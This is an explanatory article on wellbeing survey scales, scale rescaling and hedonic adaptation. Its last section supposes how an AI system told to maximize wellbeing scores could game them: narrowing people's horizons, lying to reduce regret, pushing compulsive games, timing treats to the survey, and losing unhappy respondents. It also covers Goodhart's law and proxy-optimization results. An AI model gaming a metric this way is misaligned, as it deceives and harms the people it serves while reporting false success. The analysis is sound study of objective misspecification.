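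In an online survey, Liu and Netzer asked a follow-up question about how strongly people felt. Those who then chose an extreme answer, such as "very happy", had answered the first question faster. But strength of feeling explained only about 0.5% of the variation in response times, so the method needs large samples and reveals little about any one person. Comparing two groups this way also requires that both slow down to the same degree near the borderline between answers, and older people, for example, might slow down differently from younger ones.

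Response times could also help show the shape of a relationship, such as the one between income and wellbeing. Ladder scores rise steadily with each doubling of income, but this pattern describes wellbeing itself only if the steps of the ladder are equal. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) use response times in *Time is Knowledge* to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. They say economists commonly accept this principle but had not established it empirically.

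A simpler solution is to compare medians. The median is the answer of the person in the middle when everyone is lined up from lowest to highest. Relabelling doesn't change the order, so the same person stays in the middle of each group, and the group that had the higher median still does.

But the median ignores how far everyone else is from the middle. If 51% of group B answer 10 and 49% answer 3, the median is 10, but it falls to 3 if two people in every hundred drop from 10 to 3. A policy could also leave the median unchanged while making the least satisfied third of the population much worse off. Medians avoid the problem of unequal steps because they don't measure a policy's total effect, and measuring that effect still requires knowing how large the steps are.

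### How people space the numbers

To find out, Kaiser and Lepinteur first needed a measure of how unequal the steps are. They use the standard deviation of the step sizes:

C = standard deviation of the step sizes / largest possible standard deviation

C is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole scale. On a 0-to-10 scale, the average step is 1 and the largest possible standard deviation of the steps is 3. If the five lower steps are each 1.5 and the five upper steps are each 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and C is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. On this scale an answer of 3 counts as 4.5, a 6 as 8 and a 10 as 10, so group A from the opening example leads by 8 to 7.25. The smallest C that can reverse the ranking in that example is 0.04.

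In April 2026, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 British and American adults how satisfied they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then showed participants a line with a slider for each number. The sliders for 0 and 10 were fixed at the ends, and the others started in random places. Participants moved these other sliders so that the distances between numbers matched how they had interpreted the scale when they answered. To check that people understood the task, the researchers first had them reproduce a given pattern, with a larger gap between 3 and 4 than between 7 and 8.

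Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average C was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187), after a correction for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough. Leaving the sliders in their random positions would have given a C of about 0.3. Around 36% said they had wanted the steps to be exactly equal, another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Education, ethnicity and other personal characteristics explained less than 6% of the differences in C between people.

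Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, although a value of 0.174 means the steps are about as uneven as in the example above, where the lower steps are three times as large as the upper ones. Most people's steps were probably less regular than that, since the large and small gaps fell in different places for different people. These differences should partly cancel out in a group average.

A more basic worry is that people may space numbers evenly on a line just because they are numbers, regardless of how they chose their ratings. Other methods avoid this problem. Benjamin and colleagues compared people's ratings of their height and weight with their height and weight in physical units. The average heights of the people who chose each number from 0 to 10 implied a C of about 0.14. For weight, C was 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. In a further experiment, the researchers told some people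 to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's, which gave a C of 0.12.

An older experiment used words instead of numbers. According to Kaiser and Vendrik, van Praag (1991) asked 361 people to place labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000. The distance from "very bad" to "bad" was less than half that from "bad" to "not bad, not good", and the other distances fell between these two. These distances give a C of 0.17. No single method is decisive, but the similar results from such different methods are reassuring.

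### Replicating the published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how much of the published research depends on equal steps. They reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 wellbeing papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025. For each coefficient, they looked for the least uneven scale that would overturn it. The first row of the table covers all the coefficients, and the other two cover only those the papers based their conclusions on.

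| What a relabelling can do | Any relabelling | C between 0.15 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign | 60% | 25% |
| Make a significant result insignificant | 24% | 15% |
| Make an insignificant result significant | 60% | 30% |

The September 2025 version of the paper, which predates the April 2026 slider experiment, gave a figure of about 20% instead of 25%. Either figure makes the literature look more fragile than it is, because 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers didn't print, and many of those were already close to zero. Among the main results that were significant at the 5% level, plausible scales almost never reversed the sign. Results from natural experiments, such as policy reforms, were also harder to reverse than others.

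About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost significance under plausible scales, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 remained significant at the 5% level under any relabelling.

Survey scales that measure things other than wellbeing have the same problem. Kaiser and Lepinteur also reproduced 16 papers from the top five economics journals that used such scales. When any relabelling was allowed, 58% of the signs for trust could be reversed, 56% for attitudes to risk and 44% for political preferences, compared with 41% for wellbeing in the same journals. Economists who reject life satisfaction data because the steps may be unequal should be at least as worried about survey measures of trust.

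### Trade-offs

Two policies can both improve wellbeing however the steps are spaced, but the spacing can determine which does more good. Suppose a government can afford either a job programme that moves 100 people from 3 to 4 or a tax cut that moves 150 people from 7 to 8. If the steps are equal, the tax cut does 50% more good. If the lower steps are worth 1.5 points and the upper ones 0.5, as in the earlier example, the job programme adds 150 points and the tax cut only 75. Anyone trying to maximize average wellbeing, including an AI system, constantly has to compare the sizes of benefits, and these are the comparisons that unequal steps distort most.

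The best-studied case is the ratio of unemployment's effect on wellbeing to that of log household income. A ratio of −2 means that a two-unit increase in log income would make up for being unemployed. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this ratio, averaged across the papers that included both variables, could be anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible scales, and from −1 to −10 if any relabelling is allowed. The 2025 version of their paper called a roughly tenfold range plausible, but the revision no longer supports that claim.

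The narrower range is still very wide when converted into money. Because income is measured in logarithms, a ratio of −2 means that an unemployed person would need extra income of about 6 times what they have now, while a ratio of −5 means about 147 times. The second figure should not be taken literally, because it extends the pattern far beyond the incomes of most people in the surveys. But cost-benefit analyses that convert wellbeing into money use this kind of calculation.

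A single large survey gives a narrower range. Using ladder scores from 1.2 million Americans, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated that, if the steps are equal, someone on the median household income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to offset unemployment. If C can be as high as 0.2, the amount could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. In the same data, no relabelling could reverse the finding that unemployment is associated with lower scores.

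Estimates of trade-offs between national policies have the same weakness. Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald (2001) estimated that a one-point rise in the unemployment rate lowers national wellbeing as much as a 1.7-point rise in inflation. Using slightly later European data and assuming that happiness follows a bell curve, Bond and Lang got almost the same figure, 1.73. When they stretched the top of the scale modestly, the ratio fell to 1.00. When they stretched it until happiness was about as unequally distributed as American incomes, unemployment appeared to raise average happiness, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Stretching the bottom instead raised the ratio to about 2.1. Bond and Lang suggest that this is because the people hurt most by unemployment are near the bottom of the scale, where stretching makes their losses count for more.

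## When people seem to adapt, does their wellbeing return or does their scale move?

Pricing unemployment this way also assumes that people use the scale the same way from year to year. Suppose a man's life satisfaction drops from 7 to 5 when he loses his job, and three years later, still out of work, he answers 7 again. He may have got used to being unemployed, or he may feel as bad as he did at the start but have lowered his standard for a 7.

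### How completely people adapt

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell suggested that happiness works like the sense of smell. People soon stop noticing a smell, and they also react to good and bad events but quickly return to a neutral state. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill, because people keep chasing a happiness that never lasts. If they were right, no policy could make anyone happier for long.

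The most famous evidence comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978). It compared 22 people who had won at least $50,000 in the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from roughly the same parts of the city, and with 29 rehabilitation patients who had been paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in everyday events.

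The accident victims in this study rated themselves significantly less happy than the controls. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, calculated the gap from the original data as 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Yet people often cite the study as proof that even paralysis makes little difference to happiness in the end. Prati and Senik trace this misreading to a remark in the 1978 paper that the victims' ratings were still above the middle of the scale. Most people rate themselves above the middle, so the remark doesn't show that the victims had adapted.

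The study was also too small to show much about the effect of money. With 22 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.6 standard deviations to count as significant, so the winners could have been noticeably happier without the researchers detecting it. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Brickman et al. (1978)*, 48% of the winners did not take part. The accident victims were still full-time patients, so the study could not show how they would feel after years at home.

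To measure adaptation, researchers need to follow the same people from before an event until long afterwards. Diener and colleagues review several such studies, many based on a large German panel survey. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews the more recent evidence on unemployment.

| Event | What happens to life satisfaction | How complete is adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
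| Marriage | Rises briefly, then returns to its earlier level | Complete, on average |
| Death of a spouse | Falls sharply and recovers over about eight years | Almost complete |
| Divorce | Changes for a long time | Incomplete |
| Unemployment | Falls, and falls further the longer it lasts | Little or none while it lasts |
| Disability | Stays well below its earlier level, by 1.20 standard deviations for people certified as 100% disabled | Very little over about seven years |
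| Winning the lottery | No detectable difference among 22 winners | Unclear |

These are averages, and individuals vary a lot. Over 17 years, 24% of a German sample moved significantly away from their early level of satisfaction, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more. Diener and colleagues still think people tend to return to a set point, but say that it is usually a happy one, differs between people and can change. They also reject the idea of a single set point for all of wellbeing. As people age, for example, both their pleasant and their unpleasant feelings decline. Similarly, Chan and colleagues report that unemployment clearly lowers life satisfaction but often leaves day-to-day feelings unchanged, so an unemployed person can seem fully adapted on one measure and not on the other.

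Unemployed people's reported wellbeing can also rise when they reach retirement age, even if neither their income nor their routine changes. Perhaps they feel better because nobody expects them to work any more. But they may also have started comparing themselves with other pensioners instead of people with jobs, and so rate the same life higher. None of the studies in the table can distinguish these explanations, because they record only the rating.

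### Two explanations of the same scores

Suppose a woman rates her life 8, then loses the use of her legs and rates it 4. Five years later she rates it 7.

| | Before the accident | Just after | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answer | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Her state, if she adapts and her scale stays fixed | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Her state, if she doesn't adapt and her scale moves | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the scale she uses to rate her life has shifted down by three points. The best life she now considers possible is one she would once have called a 7, so her state of 4 is seven tenths of the way up the new scale. To judge how much good a cure would do, a doctor needs to know which row is right. A cure that restored her old life would raise her state by one point if she has adapted, and by four if only her scale has moved.

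Prati and Senik express the difference in two equations. Let c be a person's circumstances, a their aspirations (the standard they judge their life by), h their state, and f the reporting function.

Hedonic adaptation: report = f(h(c, a))

Rescaling: report = f(h(c), a)

In the first equation, higher aspirations make people less satisfied with what they have. In the second, people are as satisfied as before but give a lower score. Scores alone can't show which equation is right, and both processes could happen at once.

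Some researchers, including Mark Fabian at Warwick, call rescaling "scale norming". The woman's scale moves because her circumstances changed, but people can also change their scale on purpose, for example by reminding themselves how much worse things could be.

### The Easterlin paradox

The same ambiguity affects whole countries. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country, while average happiness had not risen over decades of economic growth. People in richer countries also report higher satisfaction than people in poorer ones. This combination became known as the Easterlin paradox.

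Economists still disagree about how common it is for average life satisfaction to stay flat over the long run. According to Prati and Senik, it has been flat in most of Western Europe and North America and in some fast-growing countries such as India, but not in China or in Central and Eastern Europe. Other economists, including Stevenson and Wolfers, dispute that the long-run trend is flat at all.

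Easterlin explained the flat trend by adaptation. He argued that people's satisfaction depends on the gap between what they have and what they want, and that both rise together when everyone gets richer. In survey after survey, people also say they were less satisfied five years ago than they are now, although the surveys from five years ago show the same average as today's. Easterlin thought that people judge their past satisfaction by remembering how much they earned and working out how satisfied they would be with that income today, rather than by really remembering how satisfied they were.

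Rescaling can explain both the flat trend and the second pattern. When people look back, they may remember correctly how they felt but rate it by their current, stricter standard, which gives a lower number.

### Comparing memories with old answers

Health researchers have used people's memories to look for rescaling since the late 1970s. Suppose a patient rates her quality of life 5 before an operation and 5 again afterwards. In the "then-test", researchers also ask her after the operation to rate her life before it. If she now says 3, and remembers correctly, her scale has moved and the operation improved her life by two points, although her original scores showed no improvement.

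The weakest assumption is that the person remembers correctly. A patient may want to believe that a painful operation helped, and so remember the months before it as worse than they were. In the 1978 study, the accident victims rated their lives before the accident significantly higher than the controls rated their own pasts. The victims may have been rating their old lives by a lower standard, or remembering them too fondly.

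The paper by Prati and Senik, which has since appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics*, applies a version of the then-test to a whole country. They assembled American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people where they stood on Cantril's ladder now and where they had stood five years earlier. Their first correction works as follows:

1. In 1959, Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on average.
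2. In 1964, a different sample placed themselves at 6.81, and said that five years earlier they had been at 5.92.
3. People remember the past as slightly worse than they rated it at the time, even when their scale has had no time to change. Prati and Senik estimate this memory error at 0.12 and add it back, which gives 6.04.
4. Life in 1959 was therefore 6.58 on the scale of 1959 and 6.04 on the scale of 1964.

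The correction depends on how the scale moved, which the data can't show. If the whole scale moved up by 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54 points, the 1964 figure of 6.81 would have been 7.35 on the 1959 scale. If the bottom stayed fixed and each step became 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.09 times as large, it would have been 7.42. Prati and Senik calculate both versions. They group the surveys into ten five-year periods and repeat the correction from each period to the next.

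Average ladder scores rose by only 0.7 points between 1959 and 2008, and most of that rise coincided with changes in which survey supplied the data. After correction for the change in scale, satisfaction roughly doubles if the scale slid, and if it stretched, satisfaction reaches 17.2 on the 0-to-10 scale of 1959, about two and a half times its starting level. GDP per person almost tripled over the same period.

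### How much depends on memory

A small memory error has a large effect because the correction adds it up nine times. In the sliding version, the scale moves up by 5.57 points in total, or about 0.62 per period. If Americans remember life five years ago as 0.74 points worse than they rated it at the time, instead of 0.12, that movement disappears. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6 and still found that satisfaction had increased.

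They estimated the 0.12 figure by having about 1,600 Americans rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and recall their first rating the second time. Using it for longer periods assumes the error is the same size whether people look back two weeks or five years. To test this, the researchers asked 557 people in Britain which income bracket they had been in one and two years earlier, and compared the answers with what those people had said at the time. The average error was the same for both periods.

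This support is limited, because most people probably find it easier to remember roughly what they earned than how satisfied they were, and two years is much shorter than five. If Easterlin is right that people work out their past satisfaction from their past circumstances, the error should be larger over longer periods, because circumstances change more. The error can also be much larger elsewhere. In a South African sample, people remembered their satisfaction from two weeks earlier as about 0.45 points lower than they had rated it at the time.

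Prati himself has found biases in how people remember their wellbeing. A seminar abstract on the website of AMSE, the Aix-Marseille economics school, describes his analysis of a British survey of over 27,000 people. For 12 years the survey asked them whether they were more, less or equally satisfied compared with the year before. Their answers often contradicted the change in their own ratings, and Prati and his coauthor found that recall biases explained some of the contradictions. The American correction treats similar contradictions as evidence of rescaling, apart from the 0.12.

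An earlier German result is evidence against a moving scale. The forum discussion *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes a study in which Prati and Senik showed people nine pictures of how life satisfaction might develop, such as a flat line or a rise followed by a fall. People chose the picture that best matched their own lives, and their choices agreed well with the ratings they had given over the years. The simplest explanation is that they remembered well and kept the same scale. Bad memory and a moving scale could also have cancelled out, but that would be quite a coincidence. However, the pictures show only the general shape of a life, so a slow stretch of the scale might not have shown up.

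### Life events, children and crises

If the correction brings scores closer to people's real state, corrected scores should respond more to what happens in people's lives. Prati and Senik tested this on 27,485 year-to-year changes in German life satisfaction from the 1980s. Events such as marriage, unemployment and disability, along with changes in income, explained 1.1% of the variation in the raw changes. For the corrected changes, they explained 1.5% assuming the scale stretched and 2.2% assuming it slid. In a British online panel of 990 people, the share explained rose from 2.8% to 10 or 11% after correction.

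That improvement is impressive, but it might have happened without any rescaling. In the sliding version, the corrected change is today's rating minus today's memory of last year's satisfaction, apart from the constant for memory error. People give both answers in the same interview, so a bad mood that day can lower both and cancel out. The raw change compares answers from two interviews a year apart, when people's moods may differ. The corrected changes also predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than the raw changes did. Memory error is less of a problem in this test because the events had not happened yet, but less noise in the scores would improve these predictions too.

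The correction reverses the apparent effect of having a child. In the German data, raw life satisfaction fell by 0.15 points when people had a child. After correction, it rose by 0.20 if the scale stretched, and by a statistically insignificant 0.05 if the scale slid. One explanation is that parents are happier than before but now have a higher idea of the best possible life. Prati and Senik add that a child can change what people think a good life consists of. But parents who believe a baby should have made them happier might remember the previous year as worse than it was, which would produce the same result. When the researchers assumed a larger memory error, the effect shrank and in some cases became negative again.

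In national crises, the correction lowers scores instead of raising them. Average life satisfaction in Germany was higher in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, than in the years before. But when people were asked in 2022 to rate each of the previous five years, they remembered 2020 as clearly worse than the years before it. In France, the raw scores make 2020 one of the happiest years on record, while the corrected series falls that year, with the scale either shrinking by 3% or sliding down by 0.23 points. Meanwhile, major anxiety and depressive disorders increased by about 25% worldwide. That increase supports the corrected series, though people can become more anxious without judging their lives as a whole to be worse.

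Ukrainians gave their lives about the same rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After correction, their satisfaction fell by almost two points. It is hard to believe that the war didn't affect how people felt about their lives, so the raw scores probably miss a real fall. But the size of that fall is doubtful, because the correction uses a memory error estimated from Americans in peacetime. People under bombardment may well remember the years before the war as better than they seemed at the time.

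Some people do notice that their standards have changed. In an American survey of 1,627 people, 42% said that their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20% said it was lower and 38% saw no change. About 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. These answers also depend on memory, and the question may have suggested the idea of a moving scale to people who had never thought about it.

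Prati and Senik assume that people's scales move and that people don't adapt, and work out what would follow, without claiming to have shown that rescaling explains the flat trend. Using raw scores means making the opposite assumption, and they call both assumptions "implausibly extreme". They expect the truth to lie in between, but do not estimate how much rescaling and adaptation each contribute. The corrected series therefore does not establish that Americans became twice as satisfied, but it does mean that a flat line of scores is weak evidence that they became no more satisfied.

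### Smaller corrections

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, was the first to use people's memories of their satisfaction to correct for changes in how they use the scale. He used a question about whether people were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year before, which is easier to answer from memory than recalling a number from five years ago. But the answers give only the direction of the change, so they can't directly measure how far the scale has moved.

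In British data, Kaiser found that events usually move people's scale in the same direction as their satisfaction. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects. People who lose a job become less satisfied and lower their standards, so their scores fall by less than their satisfaction does. If this is right, adaptation studies understate how badly unemployment and widowhood affect people. The problem may still be modest for research as a whole, since most of the effects Kaiser estimated stayed about the same size after correction.

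Fabian tried to separate scale norming from bad memory. He asked people to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, then to rate it today and give the rating they would have given ten years ago. If someone remembers their early years as too gloomy, the error should lower both the start of the line and the old rating. A steeply rising line with two equal ratings suggests that the person's scale has moved. It could also mean that people answer carelessly when they have to draw and give ratings in the same survey. Some people drew a rising line but rated their satisfaction lower today than ten years ago.

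Harrison (2025) reports in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* that studies of this kind suggest rescaling affects around 10% of respondents. That is hard to reconcile with the 62% of Americans who told Prati and Senik that their idea of the best possible life had gone up or down. The studies defined rescaling differently, and many changes may be too small for the stricter tests to detect. Either way, correcting a country's average requires knowing how far people's scales have moved and in which direction, not just how many people rescale.

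### Tests without memory

One way to test for rescaling without relying on people's memories is to compare life satisfaction with reported feelings. Kahneman and the economist Alan Krueger argued in 2006 that rescaling should distort people's judgements of their whole lives but not their reports of how they feel. They found that circumstances had similar effects on both and concluded that there was little evidence of rescaling. But people also have to decide what counts as "very happy" or "often sad", so rescaling may distort their reports of feelings too.

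Harrison, a researcher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, used life events to test whether the scale had stretched. Suppose losing a job once lowered people's ratings by 0.6 points. If every step of the scale becomes twice as large, the same loss of satisfaction lowers them by only 0.3. So if the scale has stretched, life events should change ratings less than they used to, even if they affect satisfaction just as much.

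He used about 650,000 observations from the German panel from 1991 to 2022. He started with 13 events and kept the five that the survey had covered from the start and that had a clear effect in the same direction in each full five-year period. These were unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, starting a relationship and moving in with a partner. He estimated how each event changed people's satisfaction within a year, allowing for their age and for how common the event was among people of a similar age in their region.

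On average, the effects shrank by about 35%. If the events matter as much as ever and the bottom of the scale hasn't moved, today's average of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. Germans' satisfaction could therefore be around 50% higher than their answers suggest. Harrison calls this a plausible upper bound. His method can't detect whether the whole scale has shifted up or down, because a shift wouldn't change the size of the effects. If the scale also shifted down by about four points, Germans would be no more satisfied than in the 1990s.

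The results for individual events support the idea less clearly than the average does. If people's scales had stretched, all five effects should have shrunk by the same proportion. The effect of unemployment roughly halved and the effect of moving in with a partner also shrank, but there was weaker evidence that the effect of new relationships did. The effect of separation didn't change. The estimated effect of a partner's death grew by 17%, although the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 37% to a rise of 72%. Harrison points out that the two effects that didn't shrink are also measured less precisely, and chance could explain part of the difference.

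The main objection is that some events may really matter less than they did. Chan and colleagues find that the harm from unemployment depends heavily on social safety nets and on how strongly people feel they ought to work, and both can change over thirty years. Moving in with a partner may also matter less than it used to. Harrison considers such explanations ad hoc, and some of his results count against them. For example, if having unemployed neighbours reduced the shame, one might expect unemployment to do less harm where more people were unemployed, but it did not. Still, the effect of grief showed no sign of shrinking, which is a problem for the rescaling explanation because grief seems the least likely of the five to depend on benefits or social fashion.

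Prati and Senik, like most others who suspect rescaling, think that rising living standards have raised people's idea of the best possible life. If so, the decline in effects should largely disappear after controlling for income. Harrison controlled for both people's own income and the income of those they might compare themselves to, and the effects declined just as much. He still prefers rescaling to the alternatives, but accepts that rising material aspirations, the usual explanation for it, can't be the cause.

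Harrison had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*. He looked at how well low satisfaction predicted that people would leave a job or a relationship. He reasoned that rescaling should weaken this link, but it had become slightly stronger. One commenter pointed out that a stretched scale could also strengthen it. If each step covers a larger difference in satisfaction, answering 4 rather than 5 should have more bearing on whether someone leaves. Harrison came to see the result as weak evidence against a sliding scale but not against a stretched one. Other commenters suspected that leaving had become easier, which could strengthen the link without any change in how people use the scale.

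## What would a system told to maximize wellbeing scores push up?

A system whose only goal is a higher wellbeing score has no reason to favor a rise that reflects better lives over one that doesn't. Some researchers have proposed goals of roughly this type. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) suggests judging AI's success by flourishing metrics rather than narrower ones such as engagement or revenue, but warns that small errors in an objective could cause large distortions. *Position* (2026) calls for language models optimized for human wellbeing.

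An AI system might be told to raise a country's average life satisfaction score, measured from 0 to 10 in a yearly survey. It could do this by improving people's lives. It could also change how people choose a number, improve only the things that raise the score most easily, or change who answers the survey.

### Changing the ruler

In the ruler formula, a person's answer depends on their state and on the worst and best lives they consider possible. The table follows a woman whose worst possible life is always 0.

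| | State | Best life she considers possible | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Her life gets slightly worse and her horizons narrow | 56 | 70 | 8.0 |
| Her life gets much better and her horizons widen | 75 | 125 | 6.0 |

A system could hide from her how well other people live. Her answer would then rise by two points although her state had fallen by four. A scholarship abroad might improve her state by 15 but also show her what else is possible, so her answer would stay at 6.0. A system that maximizes her answer would therefore hide how others live instead of sending her abroad. If rising living standards raise people's idea of the best possible life, as some of the rescaling studies suggest, many real improvements would raise scores little or not at all.

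In the adaptation equation, aspirations affect satisfaction itself, so lowering them can make people more satisfied, as when a man stops longing for a career he can't have. But his score could rise just as much if he felt the same as before and only graded his life more generously. Both changes would count equally toward the system's objective.

Some people think that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life by one's own standards. On that view, lowering a person's standards can make them better off even if nothing else changes. Plant (2026), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that this is a type of desire theory and that it isn't plausible, although he still thinks life satisfaction surveys are useful. One of his objections is that if people decide what makes their lives go well, they could apparently reach the highest possible wellbeing just by deciding that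 they have it. Persuading everyone to do so might be the easiest plan for a system told to maximize life satisfaction.

### Cheap points

A scale with several questions gives a system more ways to raise the total. Suppose a man rates the five SWLS statements 5, 4, 5, 4 and 2, for a total of 20. The 2 is for the statement that he would change almost nothing if he could live his life over. If a system persuades him that his past decisions could hardly have gone differently, that answer might rise to 6 and his total to 24. The system could also gain four points by raising each of the other answers by one, but that might take a better job or a better flat.

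If a single state produced all five answers, the system couldn't raise the regret answer alone, but the test by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt counts strongly against this. A four-point gain from less regret may still be worth having. A counsellor who helps a man stop tormenting himself over an old mistake has done him good, but a system could get the same four points by lying to him about what happened.

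Flourishing scales also include answers that are easy to raise. Two of the sixteen answers in the overall PERMA average are about becoming absorbed and losing track of time. A compulsive video game that raises both from 4 to 9 raises the average by 10/16, or about 0.6 points, if the other answers stay the same. Players who neglect their friends might eventually give lower answers about relationships, but a system that maximizes scores over only the next month wouldn't account for that later drop.

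### Whose answers move, and who answers

A system maximizing the sum of scores would favour people with large stretchers, because their answers move most for the same change in their state. Suppose one person's stretcher is 1.6 and another's is 0.4, roughly the ends of the range in the American calibration data. The same improvement would raise the first person's score four times as much, so the system would help the first person unless helping the second took less than a quarter of the resources.

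With the ruler formula, each unit of state adds 0.14 points for someone whose best possible life is 70 and 0.08 for someone whose best is 125. The system would therefore favour people who can't imagine anything much better than what they have seen. Many of them might be poor, but that wouldn't be why the system favoured them, and a contented millionaire who couldn't imagine a much better life would get the same priority. People who only answer 0, 5 or 10 would get help only if they were close to switching from one number to the next.

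The average can also rise without anyone's answer changing. If nine people answer 7 and one answers 2, the average is 6.5. It becomes 7.0 if the unhappy person moves abroad, dies or doesn't return the form. A system maximizing the total would do worse by losing that person, because the total would fall from 65 to 63. But on a scale from 0 to 10, it would gain from any extra person who answers above 0, including someone who rates their life 1. In the Happier Lives Institute's pilot survey, people put the neutral point at about 5. Subtracting 5 from every answer would turn that 1 into a −4, and the system would no longer gain by adding people who answer below 5.

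A system could also raise scores by timing small pleasures to coincide with the survey. Survey researchers treat the effect of a good lunch as random error because it cancels out on average across respondents. A system that knew when each person would fill in the form could make sure each person had a good lunch that day.

### Which measure, over what period, for whom

Even a system that could only improve people's real states would need to be told which state to improve. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move in with her dying father. A system that maximizes her pleasant feelings over the next year would probably recommend a care home, since people who look after a relative tend to feel worse from day to day. A system that maximizes how worthwhile her activities seem to her might well recommend moving in. Her life satisfaction could depend mostly on how she looks back on the decision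 ten years later.

The choice of measure also affects how a system would spend a national budget. If the relationships Kahneman and Deaton found are causal, a system maximizing ladder scores would spend more on raising incomes, and one maximizing daily feelings would spend more on companionship and health care.

The system's choices also depend on how many years of scores it is judged on. Suppose a retraining course lowers a man's monthly score by 1 point for a year and then raises it by 0.2 points for the next twenty years. He loses 12 points in the first year and gains 48 over the next twenty, but he needs five of those years to make up the loss. A system judged on less than six years of scores would therefore tell him not to enrol. *Happiness*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, lists trade-offs over time among the problems of writing a general formula for wellbeing, along with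 how much the happiness of future people should count and how much risk to take with people's happiness.

Someone also has to decide how to combine different people's scores, because the survey data can't show which rule is right. If a village's three residents rate their lives 3, 6 and 9, a new sports ground might move the 6 to 7 and the 9 to 10, while debt relief for the same money might move the 3 to 4.5. A system that maximizes the total would build the sports ground, because it adds 2 points and debt relief adds only 1.5. A system that values equal percentage increases equally would choose debt relief, and so would one that considers only the worst-off person.

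### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People usually quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Once a company pays programmers by the line, as IBM did, the number of lines they write becomes a worse measure of their useful work.

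*Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, combines this with a statistical problem called the optimizer's curse. Suppose a system must choose among ten programmes. Five would each improve wellbeing by 10 units, and the system's estimates of their effects have a typical error of 2. The other five would each reduce wellbeing by 20, but little is known about them, so the typical error is 100. Even if all the estimates are unbiased, a system that picks the programme with the highest estimate will choose a harmful one about nine times out of ten, because at least one of the harmful programmes will usually have an estimate far above 10 by chance.

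The well-understood programmes would include job training, which researchers have evaluated many times, while the poorly understood ones would include anything new an AI system came up with. The problem gets worse as a system considers more options, because it has more chances to find one whose effects it has badly overestimated.

Optimizing a proxy can still work, though. Arbital gives an example from Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of AI safety. Suppose that score and state follow a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.6. People who score three standard deviations above the mean will then have states averaging 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and picking the highest score is still the best way to find a high state. This works for choosing among people or outcomes that already follow the pattern. But a system that changes people's lives could produce combinations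 of score and state that no survey has recorded, such as a whole population with narrow horizons and high scores.

### What an incomplete target leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when a target omits some of what people care about. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. People give a robot a target that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that target.

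The researchers prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources to increase something in the target and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the target, because community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The numbers below assume that nothing can fall below 0, that the site starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, and that the system treats revenue and engagement quality equally, and diversity and wellbeing equally.

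| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community wellbeing | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The target rises throughout. The true value also rises at first, so designers who checked the site early would conclude that the system was working.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the damage has no limit. One condition, compactness, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. If this holds, and the omitted attributes can fall low enough, optimizing any incomplete target will eventually push the true value below any given level.

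The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks that this condition misses the point. In his example, the only two good things are happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, the true value is their sum, and the resource limit is:

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

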